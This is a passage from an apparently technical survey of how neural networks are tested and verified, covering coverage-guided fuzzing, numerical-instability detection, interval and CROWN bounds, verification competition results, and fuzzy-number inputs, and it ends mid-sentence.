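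The size of the test set can hide such effects, because a larger set usually activates more neurons and contains more failures. The survey describes a 2024 study that held the size constant and varied the share of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage, which measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those from the training data, tracked that share, but measures based on neuron outputs did not.

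Pavlitskaya and colleagues review an earlier study of 100 image classifiers, in which networks with higher coverage were not necessarily more robust. Retraining that raised coverage did not reliably improve robustness either.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested whether coverage is useful by comparing searches with and without it. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, to find people in 10,000 photographs of crowds, and set aside 5,000 more to search for bugs. They changed these photographs either with ordinary edits, such as dimming, smoothing and flipping, or with an adversarial attack. A changed photograph was a bug if the detector's accuracy on it fell to 60% or less of its accuracy on the original, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. They then added the bugs to the training data and retrained, producing ten detectors for each type of change. For eight of the ten, the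 changed photographs also had to increase coverage.

Retraining helped with or without the coverage condition. With ordinary edits, accuracy on adversarial images rose by an average of 60% with the condition and 63% without it. With adversarial changes, the increases were 64% and 67%. The detectors trained without the condition also did slightly better on corrupted images. Only two detectors of each type were trained without it, so these small differences are weak evidence that coverage does harm, but they don't suggest that it helps.

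The experiment is also a limited test of the fuzzing loop. Its coverage condition can only reduce the number of bugs available for retraining, which may explain some of the difference. The condition compares each changed photograph with its own original, whereas a fuzzer compares each mutant with all earlier inputs.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeats an earlier comparison and confirms that gradient-based attacks find more defects than coverage-driven fuzzing and improve robustness more. But retraining on the gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that the fuzzer had found, even when the fuzzer was limited to differentiable edits, the kind for which an attack can compute a gradient. A developer who runs only adversarial attacks will therefore miss some failures. Coverage may not be what led the fuzzer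 to them, because blurring or rotating an image may expose different weaknesses whatever rule decides which mutants to keep.

TensorFuzz provides the best evidence that coverage guidance itself helps. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset triggered the fault. The coverage-guided fuzzer found the fault in all ten runs, while random search found it in none of its ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

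A second experiment compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of the images it tried, the fuzzer found a nearby image on which the classifiers disagreed, while random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements. If the random search mutated only the original images, though, some of the fuzzer's advantage may come from building on earlier mutants, and a search that kept randomly chosen mutants would have been a useful control.

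Other defenders of coverage blame the search method. Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) argue in *DeepSmartFuzzer* that random mutation limits earlier fuzzers. They treat mutation as a game in which one player picks a region of the image and the other picks a change to make there. A tree search, like those in game-playing programs, looks for the sequence of moves that adds the most coverage. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) pursue several coverage measures at once in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, because raising one can lower another. They report gains of about 12% on a large image network and about 40% on small ones. Both papers show that a better search reaches higher coverage, but the critics complain that higher coverage doesn't make for better tests.

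Another answer is to replace neuron coverage with a different measure. *DeepXplore* reported that using neuron coverage made its failing inputs more varied, but it measured variety by the average pixel distance from the seed. A newer measure, Neural Coverage, was designed to meet eight requirements and performed well in experiments. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that it departs from two basic principles: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. A fuzzer depends on both because it treats a rise in coverage as a sign that the latest mutant did something new.

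*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out a more basic problem that a better coverage measure would not solve. Neurons reflect what the network learned in training. If it never learned to detect an important feature, no neuron will represent that feature, and the tests can reach full coverage without including it. High coverage may then mean only that the tests share the biases of the training data.

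The studies do not support treating high coverage as a reason to stop testing. Coverage can still help decide which mutants to keep, especially when there is no gradient to guide the search for a failure. The evidence comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 89 papers in the survey, 50 used the digit-recognition network LeNet, and the survey describes language models as largely unexplored.

### Faults in the arithmetic

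The NaN experiment belongs to a branch of fuzzing in which failures are easier to define. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a calculation that is correct on paper can overflow, divide by a value that has been rounded to zero, or lose precision. The tester can compare the result with the mathematically correct one, without having to decide what a smudged digit was meant to be.

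Many of these errors produce neither a NaN nor a crash. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid et al., 2025) describes a program that uses cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. PyTorch's version treats any vector length below $10^{-8}$ as $10^{-8}$. For one pair of inputs it returned 0.840 instead of 0.910, so the program computed a cost of 0.160 instead of 0.090.

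A programmer can guard a division by checking that the divisor is not zero, but for most numerical functions the dangerous inputs are much harder to describe. Sharmin and colleagues listed 61 unstable functions and could state by hand the conditions that trigger the instability for only 11. Their tool, Soft Assertion Fuzzer, learns the conditions instead.

Sharmin and colleagues first test each function on its own. If the input 10 makes it fail and 30 does not, the tool records that 30 should decrease and 10 can stay the same. The tool then trains a small model, called a "soft assertion", on thousands of such examples. The model takes the values passed to the function and predicts whether they should increase, decrease or stay the same to cause a failure. They built these models for 25 functions.

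The fuzzer then has to work out how to change the program's input, which may be many calculations away from the unstable function. If $g$ is the calculation in between, it changes the input $x$ by

$$\Delta x = \frac{\text{signal} \times \text{rate}}{g'(x)},$$

where the signal gives the direction, the rate sets the size of the change, and $g'(x)$ is the slope of $g$ at $x$. If $g$ multiplies its input by 4, raising the value at the function by 1 means raising the input by ¼. The fuzzer also remembers earlier attempts. If 10 was too low and 100 too high, it next tries something in between.

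When the model predicts a failure, the fuzzer runs the function and checks the result with a test oracle. One kind of oracle repeats the calculation with more digits. In one case, 32-bit arithmetic gave 35 as the remainder of 1,933,053,808 divided by 53, but the correct answer is 19. The soft assertions are often wrong. Their average F1 score was between 0.61 and 0.67, where 1 is perfect and both missed failures and false alarms lower the score. Because the oracle checks each predicted failure, a wrong prediction wastes some time but does not produce a false report.

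Soft Assertion Fuzzer found all 79 known bugs in a standard collection, in an average of 0.65 seconds each. RANUM, an earlier tool, also found all 79 but took 2.2 seconds. On 15 GitHub programs whose bugs were not known in advance, Soft Assertion Fuzzer found 13 bugs, while five other tools found three each. The programs' developers have so far confirmed one of the 13. Without its record of earlier attempts, the fuzzer found 11.

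One of the 13 was in a model that looks for tumours in brain scans. For several scans that showed a tumour, it gave a score just under 0.5 and so reported none. Sharmin and colleagues traced this to the way the program set the network's weights before training, which led many neurons to output zero. With a different method, the score for one scan rose from 0.499 to 0.779. However, these scores come from two separately trained networks, and different starting weights can change a network's answers for reasons unrelated to numerical error, so this case is less clear than the cosine similarity.

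Fuzzing can also measure the precision of a model's arithmetic during training. In *FuMi* (2025), Zhang, Papadakis and Zhou add a tiny disturbance to the input of one layer and check how much its output changes. They tested 21 operations in nine common models and found that two of the most basic, convolution and linear layers, often missed their precision requirements. For attention, the operation at the centre of most language models, the largest relative error was at least 1%, 13 times what an earlier tool had measured. Their method gives a lower bound, since an untried disturbance might produce a larger error.

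### When the test finds nothing

The same limit applies whenever a search finds no failure. For the two-sensor alarm we can calculate how much a silent test is worth. Suppose the tester draws each reading independently from the range 1 to 3, with all values equally likely. The possible pairs form a square with sides of 2. The pairs that set off the alarm, where the readings differ by more than 1.5, lie in two opposite corners. Each corner is a triangle with two sides of 0.5, so together they have an area of 0.25 out of 4. The chance that one sample sets off the alarm is therefore

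$$\left(1 - \frac{1.5}{2}\right)^2 = (1 - 0.75)^2 = \frac{1}{16}.$$

The chance that all 50 samples miss is $(15/16)^{50}$, or about 4%, so a test with 50 samples finds the alarm about 96% of the time.

Raising the alarm threshold to 1.9 shrinks the corners and lowers the chance per sample to $(1 - 0.95)^2 = 1/400$. Fifty samples would trigger the alarm only about 12% of the time, and the tester would need roughly 1,200 for a 95% chance. The readings can still differ by as much as 2, so the alarm is possible at both thresholds.

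A search that follows the gradient does much better here. From (2.05, 1.95), the score rises fastest if the first reading goes up and the second goes down. With steps of 0.2, the fuzzer passes 1.5 after four steps and 1.9 after five. This case is easy because the score rises steadily to the corner. Many failures occur without a gradual rise like this, as with the classifier that worked normally until it returned NaN.

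Speed alone cannot make up for a lack of guidance when there are many inputs. If a failure occurs only when ten particular values are all in the top quarter of their ranges, random sampling finds it about once in a million tries. At the speeds Zhang and Sui measured on CIFAR-100, that would take about 19 hours one input at a time and 33 minutes in batches. If the failure needed twenty such values, even the batch fuzzer would take more than 60 years on average.

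After 50 samples without an alarm, the tester can put an upper limit of about 6% on the chance of an alarm per sample. If the chance were higher, a run that long without an alarm would occur less than 5% of the time. But the limit applies to readings drawn in the way the tester chose, and nobody has shown that the real sensors behave like that. Adding more samples can't rule out an alarm either. To do that, the tester has to calculate the highest score that any pair of readings in the range can produce.

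## Inputs given as ranges

To rule out an alarm, the tester has to deal with every reading in the range at once. If each input value lies somewhere between two known limits, the possible inputs form a box $B$. The task is to find the smallest and largest outputs that the model $f$ gives anywhere in that box:

$$y_{\min} = \min_{x \in B} f(x), \qquad y_{\max} = \max_{x \in B} f(x).$$

If every output between these two values is acceptable, no input in the box can cause a failure, however likely each input is.

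For the two-sensor alarm, the box is the square in which both readings lie between 1 and 3. The score is the absolute difference between them, so its true range is [0, 2]. Running the network only with both readings at 1 and then with both at 3 would not reveal this range, because the score is 0 both times.

Larger networks are much harder to analyze. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs 0, so if $k$ neurons could do either within the box, the network may behave in up to $2^k$ different ways. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, note that computing the exact set of outputs is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Many tools therefore start with a sound bound, a range guaranteed to contain every possible output but which may be too wide. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls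 this approximate verification. Complete verification instead solves a system of constraints that describes the network exactly.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest sound bound comes from replacing every number in the network's calculation with a range. Suppose the inputs to a layer have ranges with centres $c$ and half-widths $r$. If the layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds constants $b$, the new centres and half-widths are

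$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. The half-widths add up because, in the worst case, all the errors push the result the same way. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it turns a range $[a, b]$ into $[\max(0, a), \max(0, b)]$. Repeating these steps through the network is called interval bound propagation, or IBP, and takes about twice as much work as running the network once.

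In the alarm network, both readings have centre 2 and half-width 1. The first neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$, which has centre 0 and half-width 2, so its range is [−2, 2] before the ReLU and [0, 2] after it. The second neuron computes $x_2 - x_1$, which has the same ranges. Adding the two ranges after the ReLU gives a score between 0 and 4.

This bound is sound but twice as wide as the true range. For the score to be 4, the first reading would have to exceed the second by 2 while the second exceeded the first by 2, which is impossible. IBP keeps a separate range for each neuron, so it doesn't track that the neurons depend on the same readings. Lemesle and his coauthors give a simpler example. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2].

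If the operator raises the alarm level from 1.5 to 2.5, no reading in the box can set off the alarm, but IBP cannot show this because 2.5 is inside [0, 4]. The problem tends to get worse in deeper networks, where each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Keeping track of shared inputs

A method called CROWN keeps each neuron's bounds as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible and turns them into numbers only at the end. ReLU has a bend at 0, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If a neuron's value $z$ before the ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ below 0 and $u$ above it, then

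$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the range doesn't include values on both sides of 0, the ReLU is already a straight line and needs no approximation.

In the alarm network, the first neuron's input is $z = x_1 - x_2$ and the second's is $-z$. Both have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the first neuron outputs at most $z/2 + 1$ and the second at most $-z/2 + 1$. The $z$ terms cancel when these bounds are added, so the sum is at most 2. With both lower slopes set to 0, the lower bound is 0, so CROWN gives the true range and rules out an alarm at 2.5. With a slope of 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other, the lower bound would be −2, which is true but useless. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

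Zonotopes preserve the same link in a different way. A zonotope describes a set of values by a centre plus a sum of "noise symbols", each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The two readings become $x_1 = 2 + \varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = 2 + \varepsilon_2$. Adding values or multiplying them by weights is exact. For a ReLU whose input could be on either side of 0, the usual rule replaces the output with

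$$\lambda z + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \quad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

The new symbol covers the error from treating the bend as a straight strip. Both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are ½ in the alarm network, so the neurons output

$$\tfrac12(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_3 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_4.$$

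The first two symbols cancel in the sum, which leaves $1 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_3 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_4$. This again lies between 0 and 2.

The alarm is a favourable case because the terms cancel completely. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar network in which one neuron adds its two inputs, the other subtracts them, and each input lies between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 2, but IBP gives an upper bound of 3. The paper's zonotope also gives 3, because its error term is twice as large as the usual rule requires. A zonotope with the usual rule gives 2.5, as does CROWN. These two bounds are still above 2 because the upper line lies above the ReLU at the bend.

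Tighter bounds take more time and memory to compute. Every approximated ReLU adds a noise symbol, which has to be propagated through all later layers. PyRAT, the tool Lemesle helped write, can merge symbols to save time, and the bound stays sound but becomes wider. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) found in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* that CROWN needed substantially more memory than IBP and, in one test, took about ten times as long.

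A constrained zonotope also includes the constraints that a ReLU's output is never below 0 or below its input. This excludes impossible values, but finding the final range then requires solving an optimisation problem. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off while bounding the error from storing a network's numbers with fewer bits. They used ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Plain zonotopes were on average almost 300 times faster than an existing method that also tracks how values depend on each other. For the two smallest input boxes, constrained zonotopes gave error bounds about 70–85% narrower than that method's and took 65–80% less time. For larger boxes, the existing method gave tighter bounds.

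### Splitting the box

A tester can also keep plain interval arithmetic and split each sensor's range at 2, which divides the box into four smaller ones. When both readings are between 1 and 2, each neuron outputs at most 1, so the score is at most 2. When the first is between 2 and 3 and the second is between 1 and 2, the first neuron outputs at most 2 and the second always outputs 0, so the score is again at most 2. The other two boxes mirror these, so the overall bound is [0, 2] and an alarm at 2.5 is impossible. Splitting only one sensor's range would give an upper bound of 3, which does not rule out the alarm.

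The number of boxes doubles with every input whose range is halved. Two sensors give four boxes, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values and would give $2^{3072}$. For large inputs, verifiers usually split on neurons instead. They handle the case where a ReLU passes its input on separately from the case where it outputs 0, which removes the approximation for that neuron.

To avoid examining every combination, the verifier uses branch and bound: it bounds each piece, sets aside those it has settled and splits only the rest. PyRAT's version for ReLU networks always reaches an answer given unlimited time, but the number of pieces can still grow exponentially.

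### Verification tools and how well they do

Most verifiers combine bounds with a search for failures. PyRAT first tries random inputs and adversarial attacks, and stops if one of them breaks the required property. Otherwise it computes bounds. It returns "true", "false", "unknown" or "timeout", and a "false" comes with a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. The property can be something other than an unchanged answer. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever another aircraft is distant and much slower.

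Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. In each group, a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and the best tool received a group score of 100. The table shows five of the leading tools and a deliberately simple one.

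| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems. It combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, a new program that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second. SuperSimple runs an adversarial attack and then CROWN, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It took part in fewer groups of problems, which explains part of the gap, but the difference between the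 two percentages suggests that splitting matters much more for proofs than for finding counterexamples.

A tester's choice of tool may depend on licences. NNV and a similar tool, CORA, need MATLAB, while α,β-CROWN needs the optimisation package Gurobi for some problems. PyRAT is closed source but free for academic research. The Vanderbilt group behind NNV has released n2v, a fully open-source version in Python.

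A verifier that uses a sound method can still give wrong answers if its code has a bug. The competition includes two groups of problems that test the verifiers themselves, and the correct answers for one group are known in advance. Some tools use methods that are not sound. SobolBox estimates the output range from samples and an optimiser, and reports that a property holds if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". For large networks, NNV and n2v offer a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees.

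Rounding can also break a guarantee. PyRAT can allow for it by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, but this works only on an ordinary processor, not a graphics card. In the competition, a proof and a counterexample could contradict each other when an output was extremely close to the threshold. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses the threshold by no more than 0.0001 gets full marks but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. A tester who needs a firm guarantee should leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

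Some modest networks still cannot be fully verified. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them easier to verify, and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 5% of them overall, and on 14% for one CIFAR-10 network with colour changes limited to 2/255. That network classified 85.4% of the clean images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 60.3% safe against every allowed change.

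A verified box also covers only the inputs around one reading. Athavale and her colleagues seek a guarantee over the whole input space, which means comparing every pair of nearby inputs. Earlier work did this for networks with 15 ReLU neurons. Their tool handles up to 500 ReLU neurons in a layer. Tools that check one box at a time can handle thousands.

Finally, the box may include inputs that could never occur. In a competition problem called MetaRoom, the imprecise quantity is a camera's position, which may move by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The problem's designers converted this range into lower and upper limits for each pixel. Moving the camera changes all the pixels together, but the box lets each one vary separately. A proof for the box still covers every camera position in the range, but a counterexample may be an image the camera could never take. The same applies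 to the two sensors if they tend to err in the same direction.

### Learning the range instead

Engineers often want the output range of a physical system rather than of a network. For instance, they may know a material's stiffness only within limits and need the range of stresses in a part made from it. Simulating the part can be slow, so engineers train a network to imitate the simulation and then search for the network's highest and lowest outputs. The search runs the network many times and has to be repeated for every point where they want to know the stress.

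Faza and colleagues compared this approach with methods that produce both limits at once. The simplest is learned interval regression, in which an ordinary network takes the lower and upper limits of the inputs and predicts the limits of the output. They also trained networks so that the bounds from IBP or CROWN matched the known output ranges, and tried a variant that matched only the midpoints. In another type of network, each weight is a range. Sultana, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that interval arithmetic then bounds the output for every input and every set of weights within their ranges.

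The first test used a simple curve, $y = \sin(2x)e^{-x} + 1$, with a little random noise. In one version, the networks were trained on examples that were already ranges. In the other, the data were single points, which is what engineers usually have, so Faza and colleagues grouped nearby points and used each group's smallest and largest values as a training range. The table gives averages over ten runs with 100 training examples. Width is relative to the true range, and coverage is the share of the true range that falls inside the predicted range.

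| Method | Sound for its own network? | Width, range data | Coverage, range data | Width, point data | Coverage, point data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned interval regression | No | 1.01 | 91% | 0.56 | 55% |
| IBP | Yes | 0.93 | 81% | 0.47 | 34% |
| CROWN | Yes | 0.73 | 67% | 0.43 | 41% |
| Interval weights | Yes | 1.04 | 93% | 0.54 | 52% |
| IBP, midpoints | Yes | 2.87 | 99.8% | 3.18 | 99.8% |
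| CROWN, midpoints | Yes | 0.56 | 55% | 0.54 | 52% |
| Optimiser | No | 0.45 | 45% | 0.45 | 44% |

CROWN's bound is sound, meaning that it contains every output of the network, but here it still misses a third or more of the system's true range because the network only approximates the system. Learned interval regression predicts both limits, so it has no guarantee even for the network. The optimiser's limits are outputs that the network produces, but it may miss more extreme ones.

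With range data, most of the direct methods covered far more of the true range than the optimiser did. The comparison favours the direct methods, because the optimiser's network learned only from the centres of the ranges and predicted the average curve without the noise. With point data, most of this advantage disappeared. The coverage of learned interval regression fell from 91% to 55%, although Faza and colleagues describe the loss of performance in this test as modest. The grouping probably explains much of the loss, because the highest value in a small group is often below the highest possible value.

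The gain in speed is clearer. The optimiser took about 217 seconds to process the test set, while the slowest direct method, the network with interval weights, took 0.19 seconds.

Point data caused more trouble when the input was a whole curve, given at 100 positions, and the output was the solution of a physical equation. With 500 training examples, CROWN's coverage fell from 90% with range data to 25% with point data, and learned interval regression's coverage fell from 89% to 29%. Here the ranges made by grouping were often wrong, so a network that matched them closely learned the wrong limits. CROWN trained on midpoints reached 86% coverage, with ranges only 19% wider than the true ones. Interval weights also reached 86%, but their ranges were on average 107 times too wide, and some training runs failed. In a two-dimensional fluid flow problem, IBP trained on midpoints did best, so the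 results don't support choosing one method for general use.

A tester can apply IBP or CROWN directly to a trained model and get a guarantee for that model. Learned interval regression would produce a second model, whose predictions provide no guarantee about the first. The physical equations were also an easy case, because Faza and colleagues chose problems in which the lowest and highest inputs always produce the two ends of the output range, so two runs of the simulation are enough to find the true range. In the two-sensor alarm, both runs would give a score of 0.

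## Inputs given as fuzzy numbers

A range doesn't distinguish between the values inside it. The box for the two-sensor alarm treats readings of 1, 2 and 3 alike, although an operator who says "about 2" usually finds 2.1 easier to believe than 2.9. Paul, Ray and Saha (2020) criticize intervals for this in *Modeling Uncertainty and Imprecision in Nonmonotonic Reasoning using Fuzzy Numbers*. In one of their examples, a group of experts judges how true a statement is on a scale from 0 to 1. They agree on a moderate to high degree of truth, and the most reliable experts put it near the top. The interval from 0.4 to 1 would not show where the most reliable experts put it. A fuzzy number can show this with a degree of membership that rises between 0.4 and 0.8 and stays at its maximum up to 1.

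### Membership and alpha-cuts

A fuzzy number assigns every value $x$ a degree of membership $\mu(x)$ between 0 and 1. The simplest common shape is the triangular number $(a, b, c)$, which peaks at $b$ and falls to zero at $a$ and $c$:

$$\mu(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x-a}{b-a} & a \le x \le b, \\[4pt] \dfrac{c-x}{c-b} & b < x \le c, \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Written this way, a reading of "about 2, give or take 1" becomes $(1, 2, 3)$. The value 2 has membership 1, the values 1.5 and 2.5 have 0.5, and 1 and 3 have 0. A trapezoidal number, like the one for the experts, has a flat top. A plain interval is a trapezoid with vertical sides, so everything inside it has membership 1.

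For an imprecise input, membership measures possibility. A value with membership 1 is fully compatible with what the tester knows, and one with membership 0 is ruled out. *Revisiting some conventional statistical notions in the framework of possibility theory* (Mauris, 2015) formally distinguishes possibility from probability. A possibility distribution must peak at 1, whereas a probability density must have a total area of 1, so the possibilities of two rival outcomes need not add up to 1.

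The alpha-cut of a fuzzy number is the set of values whose membership is at least $\alpha$. For a triangular number it is the interval

$$X_\alpha = [\,a + \alpha(b-a),\; c - \alpha(c-b)\,],$$

which for $(1, 2, 3)$ gives $[1+\alpha,\, 3-\alpha]$. The cuts nest inside each other, from the whole base at $\alpha = 0$ down to the single value 2 at $\alpha = 1$.

Zadeh's extension principle carries membership from the inputs of a function to its output. If $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, then

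$$\mu_Y(y) = \sup_{f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = y} \; \min_i \, \mu_i(x_i).$$

The formula takes a minimum because a combination of inputs is only as possible as its least possible member. When several combinations lead to the same output, the most possible one determines the output's membership, so the formula takes the largest of these minimums (strictly, the supremum). *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with squaring. If −2 has membership 0.3 and 2 has membership 0.9, their square, 4, has membership 0.9.

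### Computing a fuzzy output

Applying the formula directly would mean trying every combination of inputs. With ten candidate values for each of 20 inputs, there are $10^{20}$ combinations. Alpha-cuts avoid this. Dang and colleagues prove that if $f$ is continuous and the inputs' cuts are all intervals, the output's cut at any level is the set of outputs that $f$ gives on the box formed by the input cuts at that level:

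$$Y_\alpha = f(X_{1,\alpha} \times \dots \times X_{n,\alpha}).$$

A ReLU network's scores are continuous, so the result applies to them. The tester chooses some levels, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At each level, they work out the cut of every input, treat the cuts as the sides of a box, and use the methods for ranges to find the smallest and largest output in that box. The output ranges at all the levels together give the fuzzy output. The possibility of a failure is the highest level at which the box contains a failing input.

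The number of runs needed depends on the function. If raising an input never lowers the output, the two extreme corners of the box give the extreme outputs, and $N$ levels take $2N$ runs. Fault trees, which are diagrams of how the failures of parts combine into the failure of a system, meet this condition because making a part more likely to fail never makes the system safer. Dang and colleagues took 125 randomly generated fault trees with an average of 239 nodes, replaced each failure probability with a triangular fuzzy number reaching 20% either side of it, and used ten levels. An existing fault-tree program handled each tree in under three seconds.

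Few neural networks meet the condition, and the alarm network does not. For a network that fails it, the tester has to solve $N$ verification problems instead of making $2N$ runs, and ten problems at 1,000 seconds each take almost three hours for one input. A tester who wants only the possibility of failure can get a more precise answer from the same ten problems by using bisection. The cuts are nested, so a failure that is reachable at one level is reachable at every lower level. Testing the box at the midpoint of the remaining range of levels therefore halves that range, and ten boxes locate the highest level at which failure is reachable to within 0.001.

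Keeping only the base and peak of each result and assuming a triangle between them works for addition and subtraction but not for multiplication. The product of $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(3, 4, 6)$ has a base from 3 to 18 and a peak at 8. At level 0.5, the true cut runs from $1.5 \times 3.5 = 5.25$ to $2.5 \times 5 = 12.5$, but the triangle gives 5.5 to 13. The triangle is not a sound bound because it leaves out the outputs between 5.25 and 5.5. Dang and colleagues note that approximations of this kind generally overestimate the probability that a system fails, with no guarantee on the size of the error.

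### The alarm with graded readings

Suppose the operator of the alarm is willing to say that values near 2 are more plausible than values near 1 or 3, and describes both readings as $(1, 2, 3)$. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized*, subtract fuzzy numbers one cut at a time. Here that puts the difference between the readings at level $\alpha$ in the range

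$$[(1+\alpha) - (3-\alpha),\; (3-\alpha) - (1+\alpha)] = [2\alpha - 2,\; 2 - 2\alpha].$$

The score is the size of this difference, so its exact range is $[0,\, 2-2\alpha]$. The table compares this range with the one from interval arithmetic.

| Level α | Each reading | Exact score range | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 to 2.75 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
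| 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.625 | 1.625 to 2.375 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The alarm sounds at 1.5. The score can reach that value when $2 - 2\alpha \ge 1.5$, or up to $\alpha = 0.25$, so the possibility of an alarm is 0.25. The extension principle gives the same figure, because the most possible pair that triggers the alarm is (2.75, 1.25), where both readings have membership 0.25. Any other pair that far apart puts at least one reading further from 2. The possibility of no alarm is 1, since the nominal pair (2, 2) does not trigger it. The possibility of 0.25 differs from the probability of an alarm, which was 1/16 when the readings were drawn independently and uniformly from the range.

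Interval arithmetic gives $[0,\, 4-4\alpha]$, because it ignores that the two neurons share their inputs. That range includes 1.5 up to $\alpha = 0.625$. A bound that is too wide at each level can overstate the possibility of a failure but never understate it, so 0.625 is safe but pessimistic. Nii, Tanaka and Ishibuchi (1999), in *Decreasing Excess Fuzziness Included in Fuzzy Output Vectors from Neural Networks*, call the surplus width excess fuzziness and trace it to applying the extension principle to one neuron at a time instead of to the whole network. They reduce it by splitting the cuts, as with ranges. Splitting each sensor's cut at 2 brings the possibility of an alarm back to 0.25, and so does CROWN.

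Fuzz testing can supply a lower bound on the possibility of an alarm. If a fuzzer finds that (2.9, 1.3) triggers the alarm, and the memberships of the two readings are 0.1 and 0.3, then the possibility is at least 0.1, the smaller of the two. Together with the interval bound, this places the possibility between 0.1 and 0.625 without an exact calculation.

### Comparison with the adversarial radius

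Starting from (2, 2), the smallest change that sets off the alarm raises one reading by 0.75 and lowers the other by 0.75. With size measured as the largest change to any single input, the adversarial radius $r$ is 0.75. The possibility of failure follows directly from it if every input has a symmetric triangle with the same spread $w$, the distance from peak to edge. The cut at level $\alpha$ is then a box that reaches $(1-\alpha)w$ either side of the nominal values, and it contains a failure exactly when $(1-\alpha)w \ge r$. The highest level that satisfies this gives

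$$\text{possibility of failure} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r}{w}\right).$$

With $w = 1$ and $r = 0.75$, the result is again 0.25. Here the fuzzy test only puts the radius on a different scale, so a tester who knows $r$ and $w$ can skip it. Another symmetric shape would change the figure without adding information. With a membership of $1 - (x-2)^2$, for example, the possibility of an alarm would be about 0.44, but a model with a larger radius would still never get a higher possibility of failure than one with a smaller radius.

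Suppose the operator replaces the second sensor with a better one, whose spread is 0.2. Its reading is $(1.8, 2, 2.2)$, and at level $\alpha$ the two readings can differ by at most $(1-\alpha)(1 + 0.2)$. The largest disagreement, at the base of the two fuzzy numbers, is 1.2, which is too small to trigger the alarm. The adversarial radius is still 0.75, because it depends only on the network and the nominal reading. The attack at that radius moves the second reading by 0.75, almost four times the new sensor's maximum error.

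Lopsided errors have a similar effect. If both sensors can only read too low, the operator might describe each true value as $(2, 2, 3)$. The two values can then differ by at most 1, which is too little for an alarm, so the radius is again unchanged.

An adversarial search can be adapted to take the spreads into account. Let $c_i$ be the nominal value of input $i$ and $w_i$ its spread, and measure each change in units of that spread:

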